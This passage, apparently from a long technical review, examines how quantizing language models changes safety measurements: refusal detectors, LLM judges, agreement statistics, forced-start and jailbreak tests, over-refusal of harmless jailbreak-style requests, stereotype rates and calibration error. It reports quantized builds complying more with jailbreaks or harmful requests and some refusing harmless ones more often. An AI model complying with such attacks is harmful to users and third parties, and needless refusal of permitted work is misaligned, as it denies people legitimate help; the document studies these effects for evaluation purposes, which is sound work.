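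The judge may also be wrong. Among the quantized Llama models, the judge and the patterns disagree most about the 2-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell by 56.8 points according to the patterns, but by only 2.3 according to the judge. The appendices to *Conclusive Report 134-137* include replies from this build that openly explain lock-picking and car theft, which should be rare if it refused 97.7% of harmful prompts, as the judge's results imply. Banterhearts suspects that garbled text confuses both detectors. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so we can't tell from the data which detector is closer to the truth.

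### Agreement and kappa

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled part of Kadadekar's data and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of the items (kappa 0.873). Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the classification of any of the ten suspect builds.

That last claim can't mean that both judges found a fall of at least 10 points in every build, because the first judge didn't. The most likely explanation is that the classification still depended on text patterns, which a new judge can't affect. Claude was stricter than the first judge. It labelled as compliance 371 replies that the first judge had labelled as partial refusals, typically harmful content with a disclaimer. Claude's labels might therefore show larger falls, but Kadadekar doesn't give the refusal rates based on them for individual builds.

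Kappa, a statistic introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two labellers who assign labels at random in their usual proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. With an observed agreement of 89.9%, a kappa of 0.873 implies a chance agreement of only about 20%. But two labellers who use two labels in similar proportions agree by chance at least half the time. The 0.873 probably comes from pooling refusal, bias and truthfulness labels, which raises kappa because the judges don't use bias labels on refusal prompts. For refusals alone, Banterhearts reports kappas of 0.806 on direct requests and 0.766 on jailbreaks. These are still good, but they measure agreement between two language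 models, which could both make the same mistakes.

Kappa can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose two labellers each call 97% of replies refusals and agree on 94% of all replies. Chance alone would produce agreement on $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94.2%, so kappa is slightly below zero. When the labellers call so few replies non-refusals, kappa depends on whether they pick the same ones.

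*Conclusive Report 134-137* gives a kappa of 0.013 between text patterns and a judge on AdvBench, the set of direct harmful requests, and treats this as a sign of poor agreement. On its own, so low a figure says little about a test on which the judge labels nearly every reply a refusal. Banterhearts' later report gives the raw agreement as well:

| Builds | Agreement on AdvBench | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
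| Q8_0 | 79.0% | 0.143 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.0% | 0.147 |
| Q2_K | 63.0% | 0.162 |
| AWQ | 82.7% | 0.584 |
| GPTQ | 74.5% | 0.526 |

The patterns and the judge agreed less often on GPTQ builds than on Q8_0 builds, but kappa was almost four times as high on the GPTQ builds. Banterhearts attributes this to AWQ and GPTQ builds complying more openly, which makes their replies easier to label. The difference in how often the builds refuse is at least as plausible a cause. On harmful prompts generally, the judge labelled more than 90% of replies as refusals in five of the six Q8_0 builds, compared with 42% to 78% in the AWQ and GPTQ builds for which Banterhearts lists rates. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare a detector's accuracy across builds.

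In the raw figures, the two sources disagreed on about a fifth of the replies even at 8 bits, which is a serious problem. Counting each combination of labels for each build would be more useful than kappa because it would show which way the disagreements go.

### A judge against a human reader

Kaya checked the judge in the forced-start test by reading replies to the same requests. Kaya labelled 400 pairs, each consisting of one reply from an original model and one from its 4-bit build, in random order and without knowing which was which. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, itself running at 4 bits. It agreed with Kaya on 78% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, 81% for Llama-3.2-3B and 90% for Qwen3-4B, with kappas of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. (Qwen3-4B has the highest agreement but nearly the lowest kappa because few of its replies were harmful.)

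Kaya had decided beforehand that a kappa below 0.60 would count as a failure of the judge, so the paper puts the human labels first for this test. A third source, Llama Guard 3, labelled replies as safe or unsafe. These are the shifts in harmful replies at 4 bits:

| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya's own reading | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
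| Qwen2.5-14B as judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

All three sources show Qwen2.5-3B becoming more harmful, but the increase is three times as large in the human labels as in the judge's. Most of this difference could come from a constant error. Across the original Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit build, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya's labels imply 38.3%. When the judge labelled a reply harmful, Kaya agreed 86–92% of the time. These figures imply that the judge correctly identified about 49% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and about 96% of harmless ones (its specificity).

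If those numbers were the same for the original and the build, the judge would show about 45% of the true shift. A true shift of 19.4 points would then appear as about 8.8, which is within the judge's interval of 2.8 to 9.8. The judge's 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14. So the two sources don't contradict each other, and the judge probably understated a real change.

The human estimate is itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. This is a consequence of how Kaya chose the replies to read:

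| Judge's labels for the pair (Qwen2.5-3B) | Pairs | Pairs that Kaya read |
|---|---|---|
| One reply harmful | 101 | 101 |
| Both harmful | 68 | 25 |
| Neither harmful | 393 | 25 |

The design is efficient for testing the direction of a shift. Among the 101 pairs in which the judge labelled the two replies differently, Kaya found only the 4-bit build's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9 ($p$ = 0.00017). Kaya gave both replies the same label in the other 58, so more than half of the judge's label changes disappeared when a person read the replies.

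But those 101 pairs contribute only 25/562, or 4.4 points, to the human shift. The other 15 points come from the 50 pairs in which the judge labelled both replies the same. Each pair in the last row represents almost 16 pairs, so it can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The published total is consistent with a net of five such pairs in which Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful, which would account for 14 of the 19.4 points. Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs from the last two rows if the judge failed, but did not do so. The extra labels would have narrowed the interval.

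Kaya was also the only human labeller. Hiding the source of each reply prevents bias towards one build, but another reader might still draw the line between harmful and harmless differently. If Kaya's threshold was unusually low, the 38.3% is too high, and some of the judge's "misses" were not mistakes. A second person labelling even 100 of the same replies would have shown how much the estimate depends on Kaya's threshold.

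### Replies cut off at 128 tokens

Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge concerns unfinished replies. The limit of 128 tokens is about 100 words, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached it. Many began with something like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they started to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared, while Kaya did so once the reply had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones.

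A short output limit acts like another source of detector error. If it hides the same share of compliance in both models, it shrinks the measured shift. If quantization makes a model write longer preambles before complying, the limit hides more of the quantized model's compliance and can make that model look safer than it is.

Kaya checked in two ways whether truncating replies had caused the shifts. Among the 33 pairs in which both Qwen2.5-3B replies ended before the limit, the judge's shift was +6.1 points, almost the same as for all pairs, but the interval (−6.1 to +18.2) is too wide to tell us much. The second check, which raised the limit from 128 to 384 tokens, gives better evidence. On a subset of 150 requests, the shift went from +4.0 to +6.0 points. On 150 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's fall in compliance was 10.7 points at both limits. Truncation therefore probably didn't create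 either shift, though it may have hidden part of the first.

### Judges at an unset temperature

A judge can also give different labels to the same reply. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program doesn't set a temperature for its judge, so the judge samples its verdict at the provider's default of 1.0. On borderline items, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs.

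Setting the temperature to 0 forces the judge to choose its most probable token. This helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still got inconsistent verdicts. Tamba made 690 calls in total, across two providers and several settings. According to Tamba, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting.

Those seven items were borderline, so the results don't show how often a judge changes its verdict on ordinary replies. If the judge is equally inconsistent on both models' replies, its random verdicts add label changes in both directions, which makes a real shift harder to detect but doesn't create one. If 5% of 500 replies are borderline and the judge's verdict on each is a coin toss, two gradings of the same replies will differ on about 12 of them. To measure this inconsistency, a tester only has to have the judge label one set of replies twice.

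## What do ceilings, floors and one-sided prompt sets hide?

Some tests can't reveal a change even if every label is correct. If a model refuses a request by a wide margin, quantization can weaken the refusal considerably without changing the label, so a test full of such requests will show no change. If a test contains only harmful prompts, a model that now refuses more requests of every kind will look safer.

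### Requests that nearly every model refuses

The same damage from quantization can change a model's refusal rate on one prompt set and leave it unchanged on another. Suppose a model refuses whenever its margin, the strength of its preference for refusing over complying, is above zero. On an invented set of 100 blunt requests, the margins run evenly from 5 to 9. Quantization lowers every margin by 2, to between 3 and 7, so the model still refuses all 100. On 100 harder requests, the margins run evenly from −2 to 6, so the original model complies with 25. After the same drop of 2, it complies with 50.

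Kaya's Qwen3-4B is close to the first case. Without a forced start, it refused nearly all the plain harmful requests both before and after quantization, so those requests could hardly have revealed a modest weakening like the one the jailbreak results suggested.

A score at its limit can move only one way. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 36 of the 562 plain requests (6.4%), so quantization could lower its compliance on them by at most 6.4 points, less than the 10.3-point drop its 4-bit build showed on the jailbreak prompts. In Kadadekar's study, the judge labelled all of the same model's responses as refusals, so a quantized copy could only match it or look worse.

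A drop in refusals on difficult prompts looks smaller when the average includes blunt prompts that the model still refuses. Kadadekar's set has 100 direct requests and 120 jailbreaks. If a model and its quantized build both refuse every direct request, a 10-point drop in refusals on the jailbreaks is only a 5.5-point drop overall.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) shows that a small share of a test's questions can account for most or all of the flipped answers. It compares builds of two decision models, using the probability of the chosen answer as a measure of confidence. For one model, the original was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for all the flips in the Q8_0 build, 90% in the Q4_K_M build and 86% in a build in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. Of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident,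 the NVFP4 build flipped 11. These weren't refusal tests, but a set of blunt harmful requests also consists largely of items that the original model answers with high confidence.

Such a set also gives little warning of a collapse at the next lower bit width. If all the refusals in a test have similar margins, they become fragile together. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error, and in the margin model of Xu and colleagues, two and a half times as much noise can raise a refusal's chance of flipping from 5% to 25%.

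### Percentage points and odds

A forced start supplies the opening of a compliant reply, which moves a test off its floor. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B on the same 562 requests with different numbers of supplied tokens. The odds of compliance are the number of requests the model complied with divided by the number it didn't comply with. Kaya gives the shifts in points, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

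| Tokens supplied | Original complied | 4-bit build complied | Shift in points (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (1.6%) | 24 (4.3%) | +2.7 (1.2 to 4.3) | 2.7 (1.5 to 5.0) |
| Two | 61 (10.9%) | 99 (17.6%) | +6.8 (3.7 to 9.8) | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Eight | 101 (18.0%) | 136 (24.2%) | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) |

With no supplied tokens, the shift is smallest when measured in points but largest when measured in odds. The intervals are too wide to settle whether quantization had a stronger effect in one setting than in another, since a multiplier of 1.6 lies inside all three intervals for odds, and a shift of 4 points lies just inside all three intervals for points. Kaya had planned to test whether the shift depends on the number of supplied tokens but doesn't report the result.

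Odds have some theory behind them. If the margins across prompts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with average $\mu$ and spread $s$, then the compliance rate $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-\mu/s}$$

Lowering every margin by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{\delta/s}$ whatever the starting rate, but the change in percentage points depends heavily on that rate. If the odds are multiplied by 1.6, a compliance rate of 1% becomes 1.6%, 10% becomes 15.1%, 50% becomes 61.5% and 90% becomes 93.5%.

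Llama-3.2-3B's default 4-bit build fits this well. Without a forced start, its compliance fell by 2.0 points on the plain requests and by 10.3 on the jailbreaks, which looks like a much stronger effect on jailbreaks. But the odds fell by about a third on both sets, by 32% and 35%. (The smaller fall was not significant after correction.)

The same model's MXFP4 build doesn't fit this pattern. With zero, two and eight supplied tokens, its compliance on the plain requests fell by 5.0, 5.9 and 4.1 points, while the odds of compliance fell by 79%, 26% and 18%. The 79% drop is too far from the other two to be chance. So the margins don't always move together, and converting to odds won't always make two settings comparable.

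Comparing models by percentage-point changes can be misleading when they start from different rates. Prasad and Pal saw attack success on SmolLM3-3B rise from 18.5% to 36.0% and suggested that models with weak safety are more fragile. That rise multiplies the odds by 2.5. In a model that started at 1%, the same multiplier would give 2.4%, and a rise of 1.4 points would easily be mistaken for no change. Part of the apparent link between weak safety and fragility may therefore come from measuring in points.

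Percentage points are still the right unit for estimating harm, because they give the number of extra harmful replies per hundred requests. Odds are better for comparing how strongly quantization affects models with different starting rates, but they become unstable near a floor. If the original Qwen2.5-3B had complied with 12 plain requests instead of 9, the first multiplier in the table would be 2.0 instead of 2.7, and if it had complied with none, the multiplier would be undefined. A reader who has both rates and the number of prompts can calculate either measure.

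A forced start also has a drawback, because it measures whether a model continues a compliant reply, not whether it would begin one. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the held-out jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's fall of 10.3 points shrank to a non-significant 1.3, so a tester who used only forced starts would have missed the fall.

### Measuring the margin itself

The margin can register a change that the label misses. In its simplest form, it compares the probabilities of two ways to begin a reply:

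$$m = \ln\frac{P(\text{refusing opening})}{P(\text{complying opening})}$$

If these are the only two openings and the probability of refusing falls from 99.9% to 99%, $m$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, even though the model refuses either way under greedy decoding. Unlike a refusal rate, $m$ has no maximum.

*HiFA4* (2026) gives an example from question answering. It quantizes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and examines only questions that the 16-bit model and two 4-bit versions all answered correctly. Accuracy on these questions is therefore 100% by construction, but plain 4-bit quantization still narrowed the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens.

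Researchers disagree about how quantization moves margins. According to Kaya, a study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks* (2026), found that quantization shrinks margins and does not simply add random noise to them. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives their formula for the new margin as

$$m' \approx c \cdot m + b$$

with $c$ usually below 1. If $b$ were zero, shrinking alone would never change a label, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.5$, every refusal with an original margin below 0.625 turns into compliance, and nothing changes in the other direction. A refusal with a margin of 5 holds, but its margin drops to 3.5. If the model samples at a temperature of 1 and has only these two openings, its chance of starting to comply rises from 0.7% to 2.9%. A greedy test would miss this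 entirely.

Quantization does not always shrink margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* found no shrinking in its tests of a small model that makes decisions and doesn't write text, where $c$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 from 8 bits down to 4. Over the same range, $b$ fell to −0.43 and the scatter around the line grew from 0.14 to 1.30.

A wide margin doesn't guarantee that a decision will survive quantization either. In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips* (2026), Razan and Shivam compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding, using the margin at the first token of the reply. Kaya reports that the noise model predicted too few flips, although the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. *The Vulnerability Window* found a similar underestimate when Qwen2.5-3B was used as a judge. The noise formula predicted that a 4-bit build would flip 23.6% of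 its decisions, but it flipped 37.6%. Some of the flipped decisions had margins three to five times the size of the noise.

A first-token margin doesn't measure whether the full reply is harmful. A model can start with "I cannot" and then comply, or start with "Sure" and then explain why the request is illegal. The margin can also give a misleading result when a build only words its refusals differently, just as a keyword detector does.

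*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score from deeper inside the model. Before the model writes anything, the researchers estimate which words each layer has made available for the coming reply and count those connected with risk, illegality and refusal. They do this at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their main score is the chance that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless prompt with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 1 every dangerous prompt produces a higher count than every harmless one. The score has a ceiling, but a model can't raise its score by treating every prompt as dangerous.

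Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that a model can recognize danger and still write harmful text. Kaya found a similar mismatch by measuring a model's internal state along the direction associated with refusal. In the default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, the state moved 0.80 units away from refusal with a forced start, and the build complied more often than the original. On the jailbreak prompts, the state moved 1.42 units away, but compliance did not rise. Graded scores like these can flag a build for closer testing, but someone still has to read the replies.

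### Safer, or just more reluctant?

On harmful prompts alone, Llama-3.2-3B's default 4-bit build looks like an improvement, since it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original. Kaya also ran the plain safe requests from XSTest and 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks, with elaborate role-play or framing around an innocent question. The table shows the shifts in percentage points.

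| Build | Compliance with jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless requests in jailbreak style | Refusal of plain safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | −10.3 | +5.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | −16.0 | +4.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | −2.3 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | +3.8 | −8.6 | +1.2 |

Llama's 4-bit build refused 15.2% of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. It seems to have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Kaya traces the fall in compliance to this build's particular rounding error, which is a real change in the weights but isn't necessarily an improvement.

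In points, the gain on harmful prompts is still nearly twice the loss on harmless ones, which might suggest somewhat better judgement. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, offers a fairer comparison. It measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, separately from how readily they raise the alarm:

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful prompts}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts})$$

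Here $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If every reply that didn't comply with a jailbreak counts as a refusal, the original refused 55.0% of the harmful prompts and 9.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.43. The 4-bit build refused 65.2% and 15.2%, for a $d'$ of 1.42. By this measure, the build distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original but refuses both more often.

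The estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the rise in harmless refusals runs from 1.4 to 10.0 points, which alone would allow a $d'$ from about 1.25 to 1.6. Kaya calls the comparison exploratory because it wasn't part of the registered plan. Its p-value of 0.017 is uncorrected, and Holm's correction for all six builds Kaya tested on these requests would raise it to 0.085. The same model's MXFP4 build moved in the same direction on both kinds of prompt, which gives the result some support.

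Qwen3-4B has the strongest result in the middle column. Its 4-bit build refused 12.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 21.0%, and this difference would remain significant after the same correction ($p$ = 0.0017). A tester who used only harmful prompts would call that build slightly less safe or unchanged, and miss that it had become much more useful.

Adding XSTest to a harmful prompt set would not have revealed either change, because both builds refused its plain requests about as often as their originals did. To reveal such changes, the harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones in style.

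### Flat safety scores and open-ended answers

Ferrara (2026) argues in *QuantiBias* that refusal tests and multiple-choice questions both miss what a model adds unprompted in a longer answer. The main experiment used builds of Qwen3.6-27B ranging from 16 bits per weight down to about 1. Across all of these builds, the refusal rate on harmful requests stayed near 98%, over-refusal on XSTest stayed near 33%, and accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions stayed near 97%.

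Ferrara then gave the models open-ended requests in eight languages that leave room for a stereotype without asking for one. In a newspaper-style summary, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), one example is a landlord whose late-paying tenants include both students and middle-aged people. An independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a stereotype in about a quarter of the answers. Ferrara also used Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one under test, as a judge, and ran a second bias test, CEB, in which models continue a given text. Here are the percentages of biased replies:

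| Test and judge | 4-bit build | Middle build | 1-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| CEB, independent judge | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |
| CEB, Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |

The first row supports the claim that a model can pass the usual safety tests and still put stereotypes into about a quarter of its open-ended answers. It doesn't show that quantization caused the stereotypes, because Claude's figures start at 4 bits and don't include the 16-bit original. *QuantiBias* nevertheless calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization in its abstract.

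How much the measured bias rises at lower bit widths depends on the judge. The rate nearly doubles between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds when Qwen3-8B judges the answers, but when Claude does, it rises by about 3 points and then levels off. The *QuantiBias* set has 320 prompts, too few to detect a 3-point shift reliably. Ferrara therefore treats the rise as provisional and the gap between the safety scores and the open-ended answers as the firm result. Qwen3-8B is the harder judge to trust, because on a set of 160 answers its labels were uncorrelated with either Claude's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while those two agreed with each other on 85% of the answers.

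CEB gives better evidence of a real increase. On about 960 prompts per build, the independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% in the 4-bit build to 23.0% in the nominally 2-bit build, far more than chance would produce. The rise was even larger with Qwen3-8B as the judge. The 1-bit figure is less informative because Ferrara describes that build as a separate model designed for very low precision. In a smaller comparison of five model families, none showed a clear change between 8 and 2 bits with either judge.

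Ferrara attributes the contrast to differences in margins. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and choosing unbiased options, so models do both by wide margins that rounding rarely overcomes. Models are trained less directly to keep stereotypes out of open-ended answers, so the margin there is narrow. This is plausible for the scores of 97% and 98%, which are close to their ceiling. But the over-refusal rate of 33% had plenty of room to rise or fall and also stayed flat, so wide margins can't be the whole explanation. Ferrara didn't measure the margins, and says the results are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

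The stereotypes also vary in seriousness. Qwen3-8B marked 48 answers from the 1-bit build as endorsing a stereotype, and an independent judge then rated those answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Ten scored 0, meaning they contained no biased content. Another 33 scored 2 or more for stating a generalization about a group, and none scored 4.

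## Does quantization really make a model less well calibrated?

Quantization sometimes makes a model less well calibrated, but less consistently than the literature suggests. The best evidence of this harm comes from 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B, but comparable copies of Mistral-7B hardly changed. Much of the other evidence reflects lost accuracy or differences that could be due to chance.

Calibration here concerns a model's confidence, whereas Rath and Maliakkal's bias study uses the word for answering "unknown" to ambiguous questions.

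### Where the confidence comes from

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence by reading its token probabilities, asking it to state a percentage, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate families of methods, alongside a fourth that examines the model's internal workings.

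The methods can give different confidence figures for the same answer. A model might give its answer a token probability of 60%, repeat it in seven of ten samples and state that it is 100% sure. Quantization could change one of these figures and not the others, so a result for token probabilities may not apply to stated percentages.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin $j$ contains $n_j$ of the $n$ answers, then

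$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_j - \mathrm{conf}_j\big|$$

Here is the calculation for ten invented answers:

| Bin | Confidences (✓ = right, ✗ = wrong) | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.95 ✓, 0.90 ✓, 0.90 ✗, 0.85 ✓ | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.70 ✓, 0.65 ✗, 0.60 ✓ | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.017 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.40 ✓, 0.30 ✗, 0.20 ✗ | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

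Weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.150 + 0.3 × 0.017 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.075. The ECE would be 0.045 with a single bin for all ten answers, because overconfidence in some answers would cancel underconfidence in others, and 0.365 with a separate bin for each answer. In a small test, the ECE therefore depends heavily on the choice of bins.

Some studies use bins that each hold the same number of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins. Stated percentages are hard to bin under any scheme because models tend to give round numbers. If many answers have a stated confidence of exactly 50%, a tiny shift in a bin's edge can move all of them into a different bin.

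### A perfectly calibrated model with a calibration error

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tester uses ten equal bins. With $n$ questions, each bin holds about $n/10$ answers. In a bin with confidence near $p$, chance makes the accuracy miss $p$ by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/10}}$$

ECE takes the absolute value of each miss, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel. For a normal distribution, the average absolute miss is about 0.80 standard deviations. The average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the ten bins is about 0.395, which gives

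$$\text{average ECE} \approx 0.80 \times 0.395 \times \sqrt{\frac{10}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The model's true calibration error is zero, but its measured error is about 0.10 on 100 questions, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 10,000. Using twenty bins instead of ten raises each measured figure by about 40%.

Subtracting the original's ECE from the build's does not necessarily remove this bias. Suppose both models are perfectly calibrated and answer 75% of 500 questions correctly. If the original gives every answer 75% confidence, all its answers fall into one bin, and its ECE averages about 1.5 points. If the build's confidences are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, they fill five bins, and its ECE averages about 3.2 points. The build looks less well calibrated only because its confidences vary more.

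The bias can also hide real damage, because it is largest for well-calibrated models. If the original model is perfectly calibrated with evenly spread confidences, its measured calibration error on 500 questions is about 4.5 points by chance. A quantized build whose accuracy differs from its confidence by 10 points in every bin has a measured error only slightly above 10, so the measured increase is about 6 points instead of 10.

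### Lost accuracy and lost calibration

If a quantized build gets more answers wrong but stays as confident as before, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises. Its confidence percentages become less trustworthy, but the cause is lost knowledge rather than inflated confidence. A study that reports only the ECE can't distinguish between the two.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, helps to separate them. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score breaks down into three terms:

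$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_j-\mathrm{acc}_j)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_j-\mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. The separation term is large if confident answers are right much more often than hesitant ones. This invented example compares an original model with three builds on 100 questions:

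| Model | Right answers, by confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 at 90%, 25 of 50 at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Build with inflated confidence | 45 of 50 at 100%, 25 of 50 at 60% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Build with lower accuracy | 40 of 50 at 90%, 20 of 50 at 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
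| Build with uniform confidence | 70 of 100 at 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Two of the builds have the same ECE, one because its confidence is inflated and the other because its accuracy is lower. The build with uniform confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a tester decide which answers to check. Testers should therefore report accuracy and average confidence alongside any calibration score.

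The total Brier score is an average over individual questions, so it needs no bins and doesn't have ECE's small-sample bias. The standard error for paired comparisons also applies to it. But estimating the score's separate terms requires bins in practice, which brings the bias back.

### Resampling and refitting

A tester can put a bootstrap interval around a change in ECE by resampling the questions and recalculating both models' ECE on each resample. Each sampled question must be kept with both models' answers and confidences. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) already tracks whether the same questions stay correct as models go from 8 bits to 2, and recording the confidences too would allow this calculation.

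Resampling shows how uncertain the difference is, but it makes the bias worse because each redraw adds more sampling noise. A perfectly calibrated model with a measured ECE of 0.10 on 100 questions would average about 0.14 across the redraws. A simple check is to keep each model's confidences and simulate outcomes as if they were perfectly calibrated. The average ECE of these simulations is that model's floor, the ECE expected from chance alone.

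Another check is to see whether a single adjustment repairs the build. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by one number, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $T = 1.34$, a confidence of 95% becomes 90%, and 80% becomes 74%. The adjustment keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't restore lost separation. The tester fits a separate $T$ for the original and the build on some of the questions, then compares the two on the rest. Both need adjusting for a fair comparison, because the original may be overconfident too. If the build's extra error disappears, quantization had stretched all its confidences in roughly the same way, which is easy to repair.

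### GPTQ and the probability of the right answer

Work on this question usually starts from Proskurina, Brun and colleagues' *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024). They made 4-bit GPTQ copies of thirteen models from the BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of commonsense questions. They concluded that quantization increases calibration error and lowers the models' confidence in the true answers.

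The effect was largest on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending for a text. LLaMA-7B's calibration error rose by 4.1 points from 37.8, which is the "~10%" increase that the paper mentions. Here are the original models' scores, in percent, and the changes at 4 bits, in points:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Change in average confidence | Change in probability of the right answer |
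|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.5 | 96.3 | 49.8 | 48.5 | +0.04 | −1.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.5 | 96.5 | 46.0 | 45.3 | −0.01 | −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 96.9 | 35.6 | 34.3 | +0.04 | −1.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.9 | 96.8 | 39.9 | 37.8 | −0.32 | −3.1 |

The original models were already severely overconfident, probably because of how the test computes confidence. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an ending, so small differences compound. If each of 20 tokens in one ending is 20% more probable than its counterpart in another, the first ending is 38 times as probable as the second and gets 97% of their combined probability.

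When confidences are this extreme, calibration error is roughly average confidence minus accuracy. The average probability a model gives the right answer is also nearly equal to its accuracy, because that probability is close to 1 when the model is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. These last two figures are within 0.3 points of each other in all four original models.

The falls in the last column are statistically significant, but they mostly show that the quantized models chose the right ending less often. Average confidence barely moved, and none of its changes was significant. For LLaMA-7B, the last column fell by 3.1 points and average confidence by 0.3, and the difference accounts for about 2.8 of the 4.1-point rise in calibration error. Calibration did get worse, but mainly because accuracy fell without a matching fall in confidence.

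On other tests, the direction of the change varied. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, calibration error fell by 3.5 points in the smallest OPT model and by 2.9 in the smallest BLOOM. Proskurina and colleagues give no intervals for calibration error, so it is unclear which of the smaller changes are due to more than chance. Small-sample bias is not a serious concern on HellaSwag, where the errors of 34 to 65 points are far larger than such bias is likely to produce.

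They also found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model had low confidence. Hua and colleagues likewise found that answers flipped most often on such questions.

### Small changes in both directions

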